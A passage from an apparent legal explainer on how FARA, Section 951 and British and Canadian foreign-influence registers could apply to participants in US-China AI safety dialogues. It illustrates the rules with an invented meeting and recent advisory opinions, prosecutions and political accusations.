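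Organisers have more reason to worry. In another opinion with the same title, dated 16 October 2024, the Justice Department considered an American non-profit that wanted to hold a conference abroad with a foreign research institute that no government owned or controlled. The two organisations would agree on the agenda, and the institute would pay for the venue. The non-profit would invite American policymakers and journalists and pay at least part of their travel costs. The department told the non-profit to register because it would be spending money in the institute's interest.

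Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* (2026) points out that the non-profit would have spent its own money on a conference abroad for what it considered its own purposes. If the Justice Department applied its reasoning generally, an American co-host that flew congressional staff to Singapore for an AI dialogue might have to register. In 2024 the department also told an American conference-services company to register for its planned work for a foreign non-governmental organisation.

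Caplin & Drysdale's lawyers consider the October opinion weak. In FARA.us' *DOJ Sort of Releases Six New FARA Advisory Opinions*, they argue that the department got facts wrong, never explained why a partnership between equals made one partner the other's agent, and failed to discuss whether the activity took place within the United States. These are good criticisms, and the opinion reads as if payment alone were enough to make one partner an agent. But an organiser who ignores the opinion would be relying on the department to change its position.

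The same lawyers suggest calling a joint arrangement a "memorandum of understanding" instead of a contract and checking standard clauses for language about agents. Checking the clauses is sensible, since the department noted that the draft conference agreement appeared to create an agency relationship. Changing the title probably helps less, since the department told the non-profit that worked on atrocity crimes to register even though it had been considering a memorandum of understanding.

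### The exemption that allows political work

An agent who loses the academic exemption may still qualify for the exemption for "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest". This exemption allows political activities, so it suits think tanks better. The current regulations mention only work for foreign corporations, but for about two decades the department generally extended the exemption to agents of private foreign organisations, provided that no foreign government or political party directed the work and the work did not directly promote the political interests of one.

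In January 2025 the department proposed a different test. It would weigh all the circumstances to decide whether foreign or domestic interests predominated, even when the foreign interest was entirely private. Almost everyone who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to FARA.us.

The proposal then stalled. The department had begun the process in December 2021, and public comments closed on 3 March 2025. In August 2026 it said it was considering a final rule that would adopt "many, but not all, of" the proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department promised to expand exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use, but gave no date and did not say what would happen to the proposed test. The existing regulations apply until a final rule replaces them. The department last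 updated them in 2007, according to Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026).

The department has given mixed signals about which test it uses. In October 2025 it posted 17 advisory opinions without announcement and soon took them down, perhaps because it had published them by mistake, according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025). Morrison Foerster thinks the opinions continue an effort to narrow the exemption, because the department repeatedly began by comparing foreign and domestic interests. But Caplin & Drysdale's lawyers think the department was returning to its older approach.

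They rely mainly on a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2025 about an American non-profit that recommended policy changes to US officials and whose management was appointed by a foreign organisation. The department still exempted the non-profit because its work dealt entirely with harms in the United States and did not directly promote a foreign government's interests. In January 2025 the department had also exempted joint ventures that would serve an American and a foreign company "about equally".

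The outcomes of these two cases support the more relaxed reading, at least for work with private foreign groups. An American host could argue that an AI safety dialogue benefits both sides about equally and reduces dangers to Americans. That argument is much weaker if a Chinese ministry shaped the proposals, because a foreign government's involvement weighs against the agent under both the old test and the proposed one.

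Americans who work for international bodies may also have to register. In May 2025 the Justice Department told an American employee of an intergovernmental organisation to do so, although the employee lived abroad and travelled to the United States only for meetings. One reason it refused the exemption was that the organisation was not a corporation. According to Morrison Foerster, this seems to contradict a July 2023 opinion about a consultant to an international humanitarian agency.

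Agents of private foreign principals are also exempt if they lobby and register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a less burdensome law. Agents of foreign governments cannot use this exemption, and the department's regulations exclude work whose principal beneficiary is a foreign government. The exemption might help someone who lobbies for a European research charity, but relying on it would be risky for someone who promotes a Chinese negotiating position.

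An organiser who is still unsure can request an advisory opinion. The request must concern a real plan, not only past conduct. The retired official waited 30 days for an answer, while the conference non-profit waited more than five months and had to send further information three times. Applicants should name every exemption that might apply because, according to FARA.us' *DOJ’s FARA Unit Releases 15 New Advisory Opinions*, the department considers only the issues they raise. The conference non-profit did not claim the exemption for activities that don't predominantly serve a foreign interest, and the department dismissed that exemption in a footnote.

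### What registration involves

An agent must register within ten days of becoming one, but under the October 2024 opinion, the non-profit had to register before starting work. Registrants must state under oath who their foreign principals are, what they do for them, and what money they have received and spent. They must also provide any written agreements and describe any oral ones. They must update this information every six months and keep records for three years after the relationship ends.

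The public can read the filings, and the State Department receives a copy. An agent who distributes material for the principal must file it with the Justice Department within 48 hours of starting to distribute it, and the material must carry a conspicuous notice about the foreign connection. A registered evaluator who wrote to a senator for a foreign principal would have to disclose her status in the letter. If she testified to a congressional committee for the principal, she would have to give the committee her latest registration statement.

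These duties might require a registered participant to describe conversations that the group had promised to keep private. Being labeled a foreign agent could also damage a scientist's reputation for independence, which is often why she was invited.

A person who wilfully fails to register, or wilfully makes a false or misleading filing, faces up to five years in prison and a fine that the Act sets at up to $10,000. Some lesser breaches, such as leaving the required notice off printed material, carry up to six months. Failure to register is a continuing offence. The department can also ask a court to order compliance. A non-citizen who is convicted can be deported, a serious additional risk for a Chinese scholar who has built a career in the United States. In early 2025 the department limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but a later attorney general can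 reverse that policy without a change in the law.

### Section 951 covers work that has nothing to do with politics

Section 951 applies to a narrower set of relationships but a much wider range of conduct. The U.S. Code's *Agents of foreign governments* defines an agent as an individual who agrees to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. Anyone who acts as an agent without first notifying the Attorney General faces up to ten years in prison.

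Suppose an official at a Chinese ministry asks the Chinese scholar at the US university to attend the Boston session, note which tests the American evaluator considers unreliable, and report back, and the scholar agrees. He isn't trying to influence anyone, so his activities may not be on FARA's list. But he has agreed to do a task in the United States for a foreign official, and a prosecutor could argue that he is acting under that official's direction, as covered by 18 U.S.C. § 951. Section 951 doesn't require the information to be secret and has no exemption for academic work.

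His agreement is essential. If the official only says the ministry would be interested in his impressions, and he makes no commitment, the case against him is much weaker. Section 951's definition does not include the word "request", so people who simply exchange favours can avoid it more easily than FARA. But the statute also omits "wilfully", so its text gives less protection than FARA's to someone who never knew about the duty to notify.

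Section 951 exempts diplomats and representatives whom a foreign government has "officially and publicly acknowledged and sponsored". The exemption covers an openly accredited Chinese envoy in Boston, but not a professor who follows a ministry's instructions while presenting himself as a private expert. A serving official who attends a Track 1.5 dialogue in a personal capacity may have trouble showing that his government publicly sponsored him.

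People engaged in a legal commercial transaction are exempt too. They lose the exemption if they act for Cuba or another country that the president has formally identified as a threat for this purpose, or if they have a recent conviction for certain offences, such as espionage.

| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent acts for | A foreign government, party, organisation or person abroad | A foreign government or official |
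| Link between them | Order, request, direction or control | Agreement to act under direction or control |
| Conduct covered | Activities listed in the Act, above all political ones | Any kind of act in the United States |
| Academic exemption | Yes, but political activities end it | None |
| Main duty | Register and keep disclosing | Notify the Attorney General beforehand |
| Maximum prison term | Five years | Ten years |

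### Carrying a Chinese proposal to Congress

After the Boston session, the Tsinghua professor returns to Beijing and emails the former US official a two-page proposal for joint AI testing. He asks her to take it to a congressional office she knows well. She agrees and asks the office to support the proposal.

She would probably have to register under FARA. The professor is now a person abroad, he chose her individually, and he asked for a specific action. Lobbying the office is a political activity, so the academic exemption is unavailable. She receives no money, but the Act does not require payment. Her best defence under the 2020 guidance is that he had no power over her and she felt no obligation to him. That might succeed for a single favour, but the defence is unreliable, because Covington warns that even an unpaid request to set up meetings with US officials can require registration.

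The answer would change if the congressional office had contacted her first and asked what the Chinese participants wanted, because she would then be answering an American request. It would also help if she had written her own proposal and mentioned the professor's ideas as one source among several. Her position would then be much like that of the congressman who returned from Turkey persuaded.

Her position would be worse if a ministry had written the text. If she had also agreed to follow the ministry's instructions on whom to approach and to report how those people reacted, she could face a charge under Section 951 as well.

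### Publishing the joint statement on one's own initiative

The evaluator thinks the joint statement is good and, without anyone asking her to, publishes it on her website with a short essay urging Congress to act on it. She is trying to influence US policy, and some of her co-authors work for foreign principals, but she doesn't have to register because she is not acting for any of them. According to FARA.us, courts have found that shared staff and similar opinions do not by themselves make someone an agent.

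Whether a dialogue participant becomes a foreign agent by publishing a text depends on who decided to publish it. If a Tsinghua professor asked her to place it in an American newspaper before the next round of official talks, the request would be specific and its timing would suggest a government purpose. If a contract with a Chinese co-host required her to publicise the results, she could hardly claim that she did so on her own initiative.

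A request from the British organiser would also count as a request from a foreign principal. She would then have a better chance of an exemption, provided that no government was behind him and that the work mainly served American interests or served both sides equally. She should keep the emails that show how the decision was made, since the published text won't show this.

The Tsinghua professor's own work in Boston raises a separate question, since he works for a foreign principal and is helping to write advice to the US government. If he gives his own opinions as a scholar, he can argue that he isn't acting for the university. If Tsinghua sent him to promote its position, his case is closer to that of the university vice president whom the department told to register.

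### Accepting travel from a state-linked host

A Chinese foundation with government funding offers to pay for the evaluator's flight and hotel in Singapore. She accepts, takes part in the discussion and goes home. Under the reasoning in the August 2024 opinion, she does not have to register. The foundation's links to the state don't change the result by themselves, because that opinion involved direct payment by a foreign government. Section 951 does not apply because she hasn't agreed to operate in the United States under anyone's direction.

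The result could change if the foundation expected an article in return, or asked her to brief American officials afterwards. If the same foundation later asked her in Boston to recommend its proposal to Congress, investigators might treat the flight and hotel as payment, as the Justice Department did with Billy Carter's loan. If her American non-profit paid for policymakers to join her in Singapore under an agreement with the foundation, the non-profit itself might have to register under the October 2024 opinion.

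The retired official got his favourable answer by explaining that his invitation covered only travel costs, with no fee and no pressure over what he wrote. The evaluator could ask the foundation to put the same terms in its invitation letter before she accepts.

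## Prosecutions, investigations and accusations under the US foreign-agent laws

Prosecutors have used the foreign-agent laws far more often than the Logan Act. According to FARA.us, the Justice Department brought ten criminal FARA cases against 11 people and organisations between 1988 and 2018, and ten of those defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted. Most of the defendants were lobbyists or consultants with large foreign contracts, but a few ran discussion groups, wrote articles or worked at think tanks.

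A participant may face a conviction, a criminal charge that never reaches a verdict, an official inquiry, or a public accusation. Conviction is the most serious. A public accusation requires no evidence but can still frighten an employer.

### Maria Butina's "Diplomacy Project"

Maria Butina's conviction is the one that sounds most like unofficial diplomacy. In March 2015 Butina, a Russian gun-rights activist who later studied in Washington, wrote a plan called "Description of the Diplomacy Project". According to the public radio station WYSU (2018), she argued that Russia could not repair relations with the United States through official institutions and should expand its "unofficial channels of communication", and she offered to be one of them.

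The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Butina asked a Russian billionaire for $125,000. She went to conferences to meet Republican presidential candidates, hosted "friendship dinners" for wealthy Americans and befriended leaders of the National Rifle Association, the main US gun lobby.

Much of this would have been lawful if she had done it for herself, but she coordinated the work with Alexander Torshin, a senior Russian official. After the 2016 election she sent him a note on how to "create a dialogue" with Donald Trump's advisers. Torshin doubted that Russia's foreign ministry would "go for it", according to Courthouse News. So the ideas were often hers, and the Russian government did not always want them. Having thought of a project first may not protect a dialogue participant once a foreign official is directing it.

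Maria Butina pleaded guilty in December 2018 to conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, the offence in Section 951. In April 2019 Judge Tanya Chutkan sentenced her to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. Chutkan rejected the idea that the case was a "simple misunderstanding by an overeager foreign student". Russia's foreign ministry replied that the court had punished Butina for her nationality, according to DW's *US jails Russian agent Maria Butina*.

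Butina's prosecutors defined a "backchannel" in their sentencing papers as a discreet line of communication with a foreign government that avoids official diplomacy. Many Track 1.5 meetings and some Track II meetings would fit that description. However, Butina's crime was agreeing to work in the United States for a Russian official without notifying the Attorney General. In the invented meeting, the Chinese scholar at the US university would come closest to her position if he proposed the Boston session to a ministry official and then ran it under that official's direction.

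### Sue Mi Terry's notes

Sue Mi Terry's case is closer to the daily work of American policy experts. She was a CIA analyst and a White House official before moving to think tanks, including the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 2024 a grand jury indicted her for failing to register under FARA and for conspiring to violate it. Prosecutors alleged that, in return for gifts, she promoted South Korea's positions, passed on non-public information and helped its officials meet American ones for ten years from 2013, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026).

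The Justice Department also alleged that South Korean officials paid her to write newspaper articles using positions and phrases they had supplied. She testified to the House of Representatives at least three times between 2016 and 2022. Each time she stated on a form, accurately, that she was not a registered foreign agent, so the committees heard her as an independent expert.

Terry maintained her innocence. Her lawyer said she had been a harsh critic of the government in Seoul and that prosecutors were punishing ordinary scholarly work. She also argued that they had singled her out over a close ally. According to *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, a review by the US law firm Mayer Brown, prosecutors answered that FARA covers agents of every undisclosed principal.

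On 13 October 2026, prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges against Sue Mi Terry for 12 months. Her trial was due to start two weeks later, according to Korea Pro's *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington* (2026). After the 12 months, prosecutors will drop the charges if she obeys the deal's conditions, which restrict her travel and her contacts with the South Korean government. The only reason they gave was that the deal served her interests and those of the United States.

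Terry admitted no wrongdoing, but she accepted that South Korean intelligence officers had given her $37,000 for a policy programme she ran, 19 restaurant meals and luxury goods worth about $9,245. She also accepted that she had given one of them her notes from an off-the-record meeting in 2022 with Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, according to ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026).

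The notes are the most relevant detail for people who attend dialogues. Suppose the State Department briefs the former official in the invented meeting before she flies to Singapore, on the understanding that the briefing is private. She forwards her notes to the Tsinghua professor so he can prepare. She may regard this as a courtesy, and the notes may contain nothing classified. A prosecutor could still present sending them as a service to a foreign government if the professor had asked for them on a ministry's behalf.

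The case ended without a verdict, so it did not settle whether meals and a programme grant are enough to make an analyst an agent. Even so, the charge led the Council on Foreign Relations to put Terry on unpaid leave, and she spent more than two years under indictment.

### Scholars and conveners who took instructions

Several older cases also involved people who presented themselves as educators or independent experts. The summaries on FARA.us include three relevant to policy dialogue.

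| Defendant | Public role | What prosecutors alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisar Chaudhry | President of the "Pakistan American League", supposedly an educational group | He organised roundtables with US officials for Pakistan's government and gathered information on US policy | Guilty plea under FARA in 2018 |
| Syed Ghulam Nabi Fai | Director of the Kashmiri American Council, a US non-profit | Pakistan's intelligence service secretly funded the council | Guilty plea to other charges in 2011, when prosecutors dropped the FARA charge, and later a two-year prison sentence |
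| Kaveh Afrasiabi | Political scientist and television commentator | Iran's government directed and paid for his work from 2007 | Charges in 2021, then a presidential pardon in a prisoner swap |

Chaudhry received modest rewards in the form of invitations to events, meetings with senior Pakistani officials, reimbursed expenses, and help with visas for associates and public jobs for relatives. Participants in dialogues often accept invitations and travel money. Chaudhry's case differed because he worked regularly for Pakistan's government for six years and hid this behind an educational group. Prosecutors agreed to recommend probation with six months of home detention, although the maximum sentence was five years in prison.

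### Covert work for Beijing

The conduct in the recent China cases looks quite different from a scientific meeting. On 13 May 2026 a federal jury in New York convicted Lu Jianwang, a US citizen, of acting as an illegal agent of China and of obstructing justice. *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* (Pickard, 2026) reports that Lu helped open an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan in 2022. Officials from China's Ministry of Public Security also contacted him to confirm where a pro-democracy activist lived in California. Lu later deleted his messages with Chinese officials.

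His lawyers described the office as a community centre where people played ping pong and renewed Chinese driving licences. The jury acquitted him of conspiracy, but he still faced up to 30 years in prison on the other two counts. The case was about tasks that a security ministry gave him in New York and that he carried out in secret, and it had little to do with his opinions about China.

Prosecutors have had less success where the alleged work was political. They accused Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, of acting for China by influencing what state officials said about the Uyghurs and whether they met Taiwanese representatives. The judge declared a mistrial in December 2025 because the jurors could not agree on any count, according to Mayer Brown. The government said it intended to try her again.

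On 1 December 2026, a grand jury indicted a visitor who allegedly gathered intelligence while claiming to work for a think tank. Her case falls between the preceding cases and ordinary policy work. If the allegations are true, the people she interviewed probably thought they were having a professional conversation. They were not charged, but investigators may well want to question them.

### Fewer charges, then new targets

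On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 "to instances of alleged conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She asked the department to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, where many of the earlier investigations had originated.

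Justice Department prosecutors continued most of the cases they already had, so the danger to scientists did not end. Six weeks after Bondi's memorandum, they filed the *Memorandum of Law of the United States of America in Opposition* (2025), a long brief opposing Terry's attempts to have her case dismissed. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, under FARA over a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company.

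The memorandum most clearly benefited Representative Henry Cuellar, a sitting member of Congress. Prosecutors had accused him of taking bribes to favour Azerbaijan and a Mexican bank, and they cited the memorandum when they asked a judge to dismiss the foreign-agent charges. Mayer Brown concludes that the department is focusing less on classic espionage than on secret work for a foreign government, especially an adversary. This reading is plausible but rests on few cases, and Terry's later deal fits it only partly because the foreign intelligence service she had worked with belonged to an ally.

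In September 2025, however, President Trump issued a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence, known as NSPM-7. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate FARA violations and money laundering by non-governmental organisations, Americans living abroad, and people with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks".

Almost everyone at a US-China dialogue has close ties to foreign citizens. The memorandum does not make those ties illegal, and its stated purpose of preventing political violence is unrelated to AI safety meetings. But it gives investigators a reason to examine foreign connections first and look for a FARA violation afterwards. In June 2026 the Justice Department assigned two prosecutors with experience of organised crime and terrorism cases to carry out a White House directive against political groups,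 according to Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups*.

### Congress and the non-profits

Members of Congress can demand documents and ask the Justice Department to act, though they cannot charge anyone with a crime. Environmental groups faced this pressure before AI researchers did. In June 2018 two Republicans on the House Natural Resources Committee, Bruce Westerman and the chairman, Rob Bishop, wrote to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with an office in Beijing. They asked whether it should register under FARA.

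The congressmen contrasted the NRDC's praise for China's environmental policies with its lawsuits against the US government, including the Navy. They suspected that the group softened its criticism of Beijing to protect its access to China. The NRDC replied that it worked in the public interest. The inquiry did not lead to a criminal charge, and Bishop lost the chairmanship when Democrats took control of the House in January 2019.

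An AI dialogue could raise the same suspicion. An American organiser who wants to keep meeting in Beijing has an obvious reason to be polite about Chinese policy. That may justify reading the organiser's reports sceptically, but a wish to stay welcome is much weaker evidence of agency than an instruction or a payment.

Congressional interest has grown since then. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026), from the US law firm Wiley, describes a House hearing in early 2026 on Chinese influence in American non-profits. In November 2025 Representative Lance Gooden had asked the Justice Department to investigate claims that China was channelling millions of dollars through climate charities. A pending bill, the FRONT Act, would require certain tax-exempt organisations to register if they received money from a "foreign country of concern". A dialogue organiser that accepted a Chinese grant might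 therefore have to register even if it followed nobody's instructions.

These inquiries extended to AI in June 2026, when Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign influence efforts" against American data centres. He alleged that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was manipulating public opinion and complained that nobody in it had faced a FARA charge. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on the same subject a few days earlier.

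### The warning of 16 September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department published a reminder about FARA and Section 951. The department described the two laws as a way to stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents, false affiliations and covert funding to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) quotes the passage and suggests that more enforcement may follow after a quiet year.

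The Justice Department warned "both citizens and noncitizens" that anyone who acts "as an agent of any foreign power to carry out any public activity" must register or face civil or criminal penalties, including up to five years in prison. It gave the example of public demonstrations "designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power". It added that it protects the First Amendment rights of people who want to express their opinions. Hampton (2026) points out in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* that the department named no person or organisation and did not mention AI, data centres or any particular protest.

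Critics connected the department's 16 September warning to AI because of its timing. On 14 September, Trump had posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He told "Traitors" to beware. In another post, he described people who say AI will destroy the world as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". On 19 September, he said the government could use the existing criminal and civil justice system against "BAD" actors.

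Klippenstein, a journalist, concluded from the posts, the warning and Cotton's letter that the administration was targeting opponents of AI. The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York, thought the warning was aimed at opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. In a letter that the Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement republished as *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), the Forum argued that the department wanted to intimidate them. House Republicans had subpoenaed the Forum's internal communications and financial records a few weeks earlier.

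Both interpretations are inferences from what happened around the same time, and they differ on the target. The department may have had both groups in mind, or neither. Klippenstein's theory is reasonable given the President's posts, but no public document confirms it.

Klippenstein also overstated the legal effect of the department's warning. He wrote that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government, but left out the condition that the person must be acting as that power's agent. With that condition included, the warning creates no new duty.

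Still, the department made its message needlessly hard to understand by using a protest as its example and not explaining how agreeing with a foreign government differs from working for it. A cautious university lawyer who read the message alongside the President's posts could reasonably advise a researcher to postpone a joint statement with Chinese colleagues.

### The Sanders forum

The most prominent public accusations against an AI dialogue came in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum at the Capitol on 29 April. The four speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Xue Lan of Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Sanders streamed the forum live for about 75 minutes, according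 to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

All four said that warnings about human extinction from AI were not exaggerated. Zeng argued that perfectly safe AI may be scientifically impossible. Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race inaccurate and proposed that scientists from both countries develop safety standards and technical protocols together. He also praised China's flexible approach to regulation but admitted it had "weaknesses and problems", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

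Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attacked Sanders beforehand for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected. Fox News accused Sanders of cosying up to Chinese officials, and *The Washington Post* called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Semafor reports that Sanders defended the invitations by arguing that the US could compete with China and still work with it on safety.

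None of these accounts of the forum mentions a subpoena, a demand to register or a charge against anyone involved. A FARA case would have been difficult to build. Prosecutors would have needed evidence that a Chinese body had directed one of the speakers, and the critics offered none. The request to speak came from Sanders, a US senator, who chose the speakers himself. Their remarks were public, as was Xue's position as head of a national AI governance committee.

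Bessent's later conduct also weakens his objection. Less than five months after the forum, he was proposing an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Unlike Sanders's guests, he had the authority to do so, but he and Sanders apparently agreed that some AI risks require talking to China.

People can make public accusations with little or no evidence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a large data centre in Utah, promoted the claim that China was paying the project's opponents. He later admitted he had "no evidence", and two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation, Hampton reports. A scientist who was similarly accused over a conference could also sue, but few would want to spend years in court.

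### Disclosure and free speech

The government has a good argument for making foreign agents identify themselves, since they remain free to speak. A congressional committee hearing from a Korea expert would want to know if intelligence officers had supplied some of her phrases. Senators reading the joint statement from the invented meeting would have an equally good reason to want to know if a Chinese ministry had written one of its paragraphs.

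The People's Forum argues that the government is treating people as suspects because their opinions match those of a foreign state. Under the law, a shared opinion does not make anyone an agent, but the argument is more convincing as an account of how an inquiry might begin. Investigators can see what someone says in public before they obtain the emails and bank records that could reveal any instructions or payments. When a president describes warnings about AI as part of a plot that pleases China, a scientist who gives such warnings alongside Chinese colleagues is an easy target for investigation.

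Disclosure is therefore easiest to defend when officials already have evidence of secret money or instructions, as they did with Butina and Lu. An inquiry that starts from a person's views on AI and then looks for a foreign principal to explain them is much harder to defend.

The Justice Department has mistaken campaigners against a dangerous technology for foreign agents before. In 1951 a grand jury indicted the Peace Information Center, an American group that had sought support for a ban on nuclear weapons, and five of its officers for failing to register under FARA, according to FARA.us. Its chairman was the writer W.E.B. Du Bois, then in his eighties. The judge acquitted the defendants that November because prosecutors had not proved they were working for a foreign organisation. The centre had closed in 1950, after the department demanded that it register.

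## Foreign-influence registers in Britain, Australia, Canada and US states

A British organiser or a Canadian scientist may also have to register at home. Australia opened a foreign-influence register in 2018, Britain in July 2025 and Canada in August 2026, and US states have begun to pass their own laws. Like FARA, these laws require disclosure but do not ban the work.

### Britain's two tiers

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has a political influence tier, which covers every foreign state except Ireland, and an enhanced tier for states and organisations that ministers have named as a particular risk. The political influence tier requires people to register if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics or to arrange for others to do so. Influencing politics includes lobbying ministers, senior civil servants and members of Parliament.

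Under FARA, a request can make someone an agent, but the British test of "direction" is narrower. According to Wonkhe's *The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has sector-specific implications*, direction implies a power relationship, such as a contract, a conditional payment, a threat or a promise of future benefits. Genuine collaboration and very general requests do not count.

The Home Office's *Sector Specific Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025), written for universities and researchers, illustrates the difference with a British institute preparing a policy brief on self-driving cars. The institute asks a foreign government about its experience, chooses which of the government's data to use and presents the brief to ministers. It does not have to register, but it would have to if the government told it to include particular information and hinted that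 a separate commercial deal depended on its doing so.

Foreign powers include governments, their ministries and agencies, local authorities and governing political parties, such as the Chinese Communist Party. State ownership alone does not make a university a foreign power, so Tsinghua would normally fall outside the definition. But Chinese universities have party committees, and an instruction from one would be harder to classify than an instruction from a dean.

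The scheme has no general exemption for academic work, but most researchers don't need one. They stay outside the political influence tier as long as they have complete discretion over their conclusions and recommendations and no foreign power directs them to lobby. A publication also falls outside this tier if it makes reasonably clear that a foreign power directed it. Arrangements are exempt if a UK government department is a party to them.

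The enhanced tier covers a much wider range of conduct, which can include running a conference, doing research or sending information abroad. Its maximum prison sentence is five years, compared with two under the political influence tier.

China as a whole is not on the enhanced tier, which covers Russia and Iran, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. The Guardian's *China warned Foreign Office over new rules* (2025) reports that ministers have considered adding parts of the Chinese political system and that Beijing warned the Foreign Office about the rules. In March 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) said that listing selected Chinese state-linked bodies was still under consideration. On 21 May a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, said the government had not made a final decision about other countries, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence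 Registration Scheme* (2026), which reproduces written parliamentary answers. Parliament would have to consider any addition, so organisers should get some warning.

### What the British organiser would have to register

The organiser of the hypothetical meeting works in London but chairs its two sessions in Singapore and Boston. Only activities in the UK need registering, so the sessions do not need to be registered. The joint statement is addressed to Washington and Beijing, while the political influence tier concerns British politics. Even if a Chinese ministry paid the organiser to arrange the meeting, he would probably have nothing to register under that tier.

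Suppose the ministry then offers to fund another dialogue if he presents the joint statement to Britain's technology secretary and urges her to support it, and he agrees. The ministry is a foreign power, the conditional funding amounts to direction, and the presentation is a political influence activity, so he must register within 28 calendar days of agreeing. During those 28 days, he may meet the technology secretary before registering.

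The Home Office counts informal agreements as arrangements, so a handshake can create one, but a conversation that never leads to an agreement does not count. The deadline runs from the day a vague offer of help becomes a commitment, not from the day the organiser lobbies, so he should record when that happens.

If Tsinghua made the same offer on its own initiative, he would not have to register. If he learned that a ministry had directed the offer, he would need to check before acting that someone had registered the ministry's arrangement. The law protects people who had no way of knowing that a foreign power was behind their work. Participants have no general duty to investigate every partner, but they cannot ignore evidence they already have.

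If ministers put the Chinese ministry on the enhanced tier, writing the agenda in London at the ministry's direction could require registration, even for a meeting in Singapore, as could emailing the ministry the notes afterwards. He would have to register within ten calendar days of the agreement and before starting the work.

Listing the ministry would not automatically list Tsinghua. The Home Office gives the example of a professor from a state-controlled university in a listed country who visits Britain for research. If his government has funded the trip on condition that he engages with British researchers, he must register before he meets them. If the research is independent of his government, neither he nor his British host has to register. The host should ask who set the terms of the visit, because the host can't tell from the professor's nationality or employer.

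A registered organiser would also have to report important changes, such as an extended end date, within 14 days. Some details of political influence work appear on a public register, though applicants can ask officials to withhold commercially sensitive information. Reputational damage alone is not a sufficient reason to withhold information. Enhanced-tier registrations unrelated to political influence stay unpublished.

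### Few British registrations, and a separate spying offence

The public register held only 11 registrations on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. This might mean that few people need to register, or that many who need to have not. In a June answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government said it refers suspected offences to the police where appropriate, but it left prosecution figures for an annual report due after 30 June.

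In April 2026 a parliamentary question was raised about whether Inter Mediate, a British charity that mediates in armed conflicts, had registered. The minister declined to comment on specific organisations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Inter Mediate* (2026). Such a question can embarrass a dialogue organiser who has no duty to register, because the public register does not show whether someone missing from it is exempt or has broken the law.

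Registration does not protect anyone who helps a foreign intelligence service. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, the same Act that created the register, makes it a crime to give such a service material help with activities in the UK, or with activities abroad that harm the UK's safety or interests. A person can commit the offence without intending to help, if they ought reasonably to have known that their conduct might do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

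This offence matters to the organiser because he keeps the notes of the hypothetical meeting. Suppose a British guest joins the Singapore session and describes weaknesses in the UK government's methods for testing AI models. A Chinese contact who has shown unusual interest in British officials then asks for the full notes. If the contact works for an intelligence service, a prosecutor could argue that the warning signs were obvious, and the fact that the notes were unclassified would not be a sufficient defence on its own.

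Prosecutors have used this law in cases connected with China. In 2024 they charged Chung Biu Yuen and Chi Leung Wai with assisting Hong Kong's intelligence service. The question Lord Hanson answered in May 2026 cited the two men's recent convictions as a reason to put China on the enhanced tier.

### Canada's wider net

Canada's Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act came into force on 4 August 2026. It requires people to register arrangements with a foreign principal to influence a Canadian political or governmental process, from Parliament to a town council. Fasken's *Canada's Foreign Agent Registry is Here* (2026) lists three kinds of activity: communicating with public office holders, spreading information by any means, and distributing money, items or services.

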